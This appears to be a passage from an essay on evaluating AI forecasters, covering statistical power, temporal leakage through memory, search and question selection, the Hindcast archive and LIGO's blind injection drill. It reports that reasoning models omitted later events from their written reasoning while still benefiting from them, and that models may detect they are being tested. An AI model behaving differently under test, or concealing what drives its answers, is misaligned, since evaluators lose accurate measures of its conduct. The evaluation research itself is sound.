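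A difference of 0.02 is not small. We would expect it between someone who always gives the right probability and someone who is always 14 percentage points off, since 0.14² is about 0.02. MacKay (2025) works through a similar case in *Who has the best probabilities?*, where the true probability is always 50% and one forecaster is 10 points off. That forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who always says 50% over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

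Even the figure of 440 assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions. This matters because some questions are much harder than others. In Jenkins and Cardei's main set, differences between questions explained 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models explained 0.5%. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that comparing scores question by question can reveal that one forecaster is always 1% closer to the truth, which separate confidence intervals would struggle to show. Miller's formula implies that if two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

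Existing question sets are barely large enough for this test. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), one set from a Metaculus tournament has 113 questions, and each fortnightly round of the benchmark ForecastBench has about 500. If s is 0.15, a test with 113 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.04 or more. Few of these questions are likely to have closed before the forecast, and even fewer are likely to have a usable trace as well.

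Questions that depend on the same event also provide less evidence about a forecaster than the same number of independent questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a forecaster who predicts, before the 2024 election, what will happen in American politics in 2025. The forecaster could answer every question as if one candidate were certain to win, and half the time this would produce a better record than honest forecasting.

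The four-cell test avoids most of this because it grades how far a forecast moved, and the correct movement doesn't depend on how the vote came out. With the standard error above, a single item would be enough to identify a forecaster who treats a closed question as open. Drawing a general conclusion about a model would still require many different stories, because twenty variations on one boardroom story might all share the same quirk. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

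### When the answer leaks into the test

In any test on past events, the answer is already settled and usually public. News reports, updated web pages and the training data of newer models may contain traces of it. *Temporal leakage* occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches a forecaster during such a test.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull toward the outcome:

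forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is how much of the answer the model has absorbed, and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the honest forecast is 40%, the answer is yes and w is one half, the model's forecast will be 70%. This is close to the 73% that a good forecaster would give after hearing about the ballroom, so partial absorption of the answer can look like skill with traces. The model's Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement it would get if w were 1.

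Leakage can also make a model look worse at using evidence than it is. A model that has memorized the result well may start at 99% and barely change its forecast after either the fire or the booking, so it looks like a forecaster who ignores all late news.

#### Leaks through memory

The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on questions that resolved before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four of the five did significantly better on the older questions and so failed the check. A model's training data covers the period just before its cutoff, which legitimately helps it predict events soon afterwards.

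Researchers have proved that no number of scores can separate a forecaster's honest advantage from leakage without an outside reference. One reference is a comparable model whose training ended before the questions resolved. Another is the forecaster's own training cutoff, since honest knowledge should fade gradually while memorized answers stop abruptly. Using these methods, the researchers found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the tested boundaries in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

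Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only what they could have known before 1 January 2023. They compared the models' performance on about 200 questions that had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and about 276 that resolved after every cutoff. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

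Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. Models trained to reason at length avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of their written reasoning, but their remaining gap in Brier score was larger than the other models' (0.097 compared with 0.067).

To test whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came before the reported training cutoff of one DeepSeek model but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that came after both cutoffs. Difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from training data about the preceding months rather than data containing the answers.

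#### Leaks through search

Many tests let a model search the web but filter out pages dated after the forecast. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is for date-filtered web searches to reveal information from after the cutoff date, using about 390 resolved questions and more than 70,000 pages.

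| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page containing a major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41% | 55% |

They then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it was given only clean pages and 0.108 when it was given pages with major leaks. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, since they chose these 93 because of the leaks. The same model also judged which pages leaked, though it agreed with human reviewers fairly well.

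Some pages revealed the answer by what they left out. For a question asked in 2021 about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filtered search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

Search rankings can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute was prominent in the results, although the institute became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

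#### Leaks through the choice of questions

A question's inclusion in a test can also give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the question has already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 10% of the questions in PROPHET, the benchmark with the causal score, were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved. They propose using only questions whose answer would be known by the time of the test, whichever way they resolved.

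Whoever selects the evidence can leak the answer without stating it. Jenkins and Cardei had one AI system write summaries of the evidence on 40 questions, once knowing the outcomes and once not. Before seeing any evidence, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 52%. The informed summaries raised this to 69%, and the blind ones raised it to only 57%. An earlier check had found obvious leaks in just 1.67% of the informed summaries. The blind summaries may also have been weaker for reasons other than leakage, because the decisive facts sometimes came out late. In a four-cell test, someone who doesn't know the outcome should therefore choose the traces.

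### Hindcast's frozen archive

A safer way to use past questions is to save the evidence before the answer comes out. For *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Searches return only items created before a chosen cutoff. They tested nine models on 216 Polymarket questions, setting the cutoff at the day before each market closed or the end of the archive, whichever came first. All nine models predated the period of the questions, so they were also less likely to have learned the answers in training.

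Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive helped with sports and awards but hurt in entertainment, where eight of the models together lost 31 more correct answers than they gained. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Few songs do, but the models found excited fans and treated their excitement as evidence that the song would.

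These gains probably overstate how useful such an archive would be in general. Ye and colleagues kept only questions with strong evidence in the archive, and to select posts, they scored each one by whether it supported the side that turned out to be right. They also dropped posts with a voting score below 5, and some of the votes may have been cast after the cutoff.

Hindcast doesn't separate open from settled questions, but a tester could adapt its design to do so. The cutoff can go anywhere in a question's timeline, so the tester could set one just before the outcome is settled and another just before it is announced, then add or remove a single trace. The timing has to be more exact than in most tests. On the day the Nobel Peace Prize is announced, a post about betting at one in the morning is fair evidence, but a post from noon gives the answer.

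Live tests avoid leakage altogether, and settled questions suit them well because the answers often arrive within days. This is the case when a forecaster starts after the polls have closed, or after the month covered by a statistic has ended. With other questions the wait can be months or years, which is the usual objection to live tests. Reaching 440 questions would still take some time.

### LIGO's secret test signal

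Physicists have used a sealed answer to test a large group of reasoners. LIGO and Virgo are observatories that look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions between black holes. By 2010, nobody had detected one directly. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes how the scientists agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data. Those colleagues might also add none, and the answer went into an envelope.

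On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a strong signal that the scientists did not know was fake. They spent six months analyzing it and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They learned that the signal was fake when they opened the envelope on 14 March 2011, with about 300 people in the room.

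During those six months, the origin of the signal was already settled, and the analysts could have looked at evidence of it. The equipment that moved the detectors' mirrors left a record in separate data channels, which the analysts promised not to check. Katsavounidis (2021), in *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”*, lists this honor code among the rules, along with a commitment to submit the paper unchanged if the envelope was empty.

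The vote before the opening is the part most worth copying, because it recorded the scientists' conclusions and reasons before anyone could adjust the reasons to fit the answer. Designers of a forecasting test should likewise write down the correct movement for every item before they run any models.

The envelope also contained a mistake. The analysts had placed the source in the constellation Canis Major and thought it was probably two black holes, but the fake signal was meant to represent a black hole and a neutron star elsewhere in the sky. The team behind the fake had used old software with two bugs, and once the analysts allowed for these, they got the right answers. A test item about an invented boardroom can contain similar errors, so when several good forecasters agree on a "wrong" answer, the item is worth checking first.

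The drill tested whether the group could find and describe a signal. It could not show how often they would be wrong, because it included only one signal. But it proved useful in September 2015, when the detectors recorded what became the first confirmed gravitational wave. Two of the scientists recall in Nautilus that this time they asked to see the secret channel and found nothing in it. They then reused the checklist from 2010.

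### Objections to the test

The LIGO scientists knew that any signal might be a drill, and language models may also detect that they are being tested. Telling a model that the ballots are final is an obvious hint. The model might use it in a test but miss the same fact in a long news article, so its score would measure what it can do when prompted rather than what it normally does. Katsavounidis describes a different risk, that people may put less effort into analyzing a signal they suspect is fake.

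Hiding the closure time among other details and showing each model only one version of a story per conversation would help. The test should also mix fires with bookings, so that a model can't do well by learning that late news never matters. Live questions are the best protection, because they look exactly like real requests for forecasts.

A more serious objection is that real news is rarely purely causal. Late events often share causes with the outcome, just as the lender's public warning shared causes with its private pressure on the directors. A model that reacts to such an event may be responding to a connection that the test's designers missed, so counting the change in its forecast as an error would be unfair.

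Accidents such as burst water mains are the safest real examples, though there may not be many. For other events, experts could estimate a range for the likelihood ratio, and only a change in the forecast outside that range would count against the forecaster. If they put the ratio between 0.9 and 1.2, for instance, any change in log-odds from −0.11 to +0.18 would be acceptable.

Testers could also compare a forecaster's reactions to similar events just before and just after an outcome is settled. For example, a damaging story about a candidate might come out the day before an election in some cases and the day after in others. Either story may be evidence of problems that voters already knew about, but only the earlier one can change votes. A forecaster who makes the distinction should therefore react less, on average, to the later stories, even if nobody knows exactly how large either reaction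 should be.
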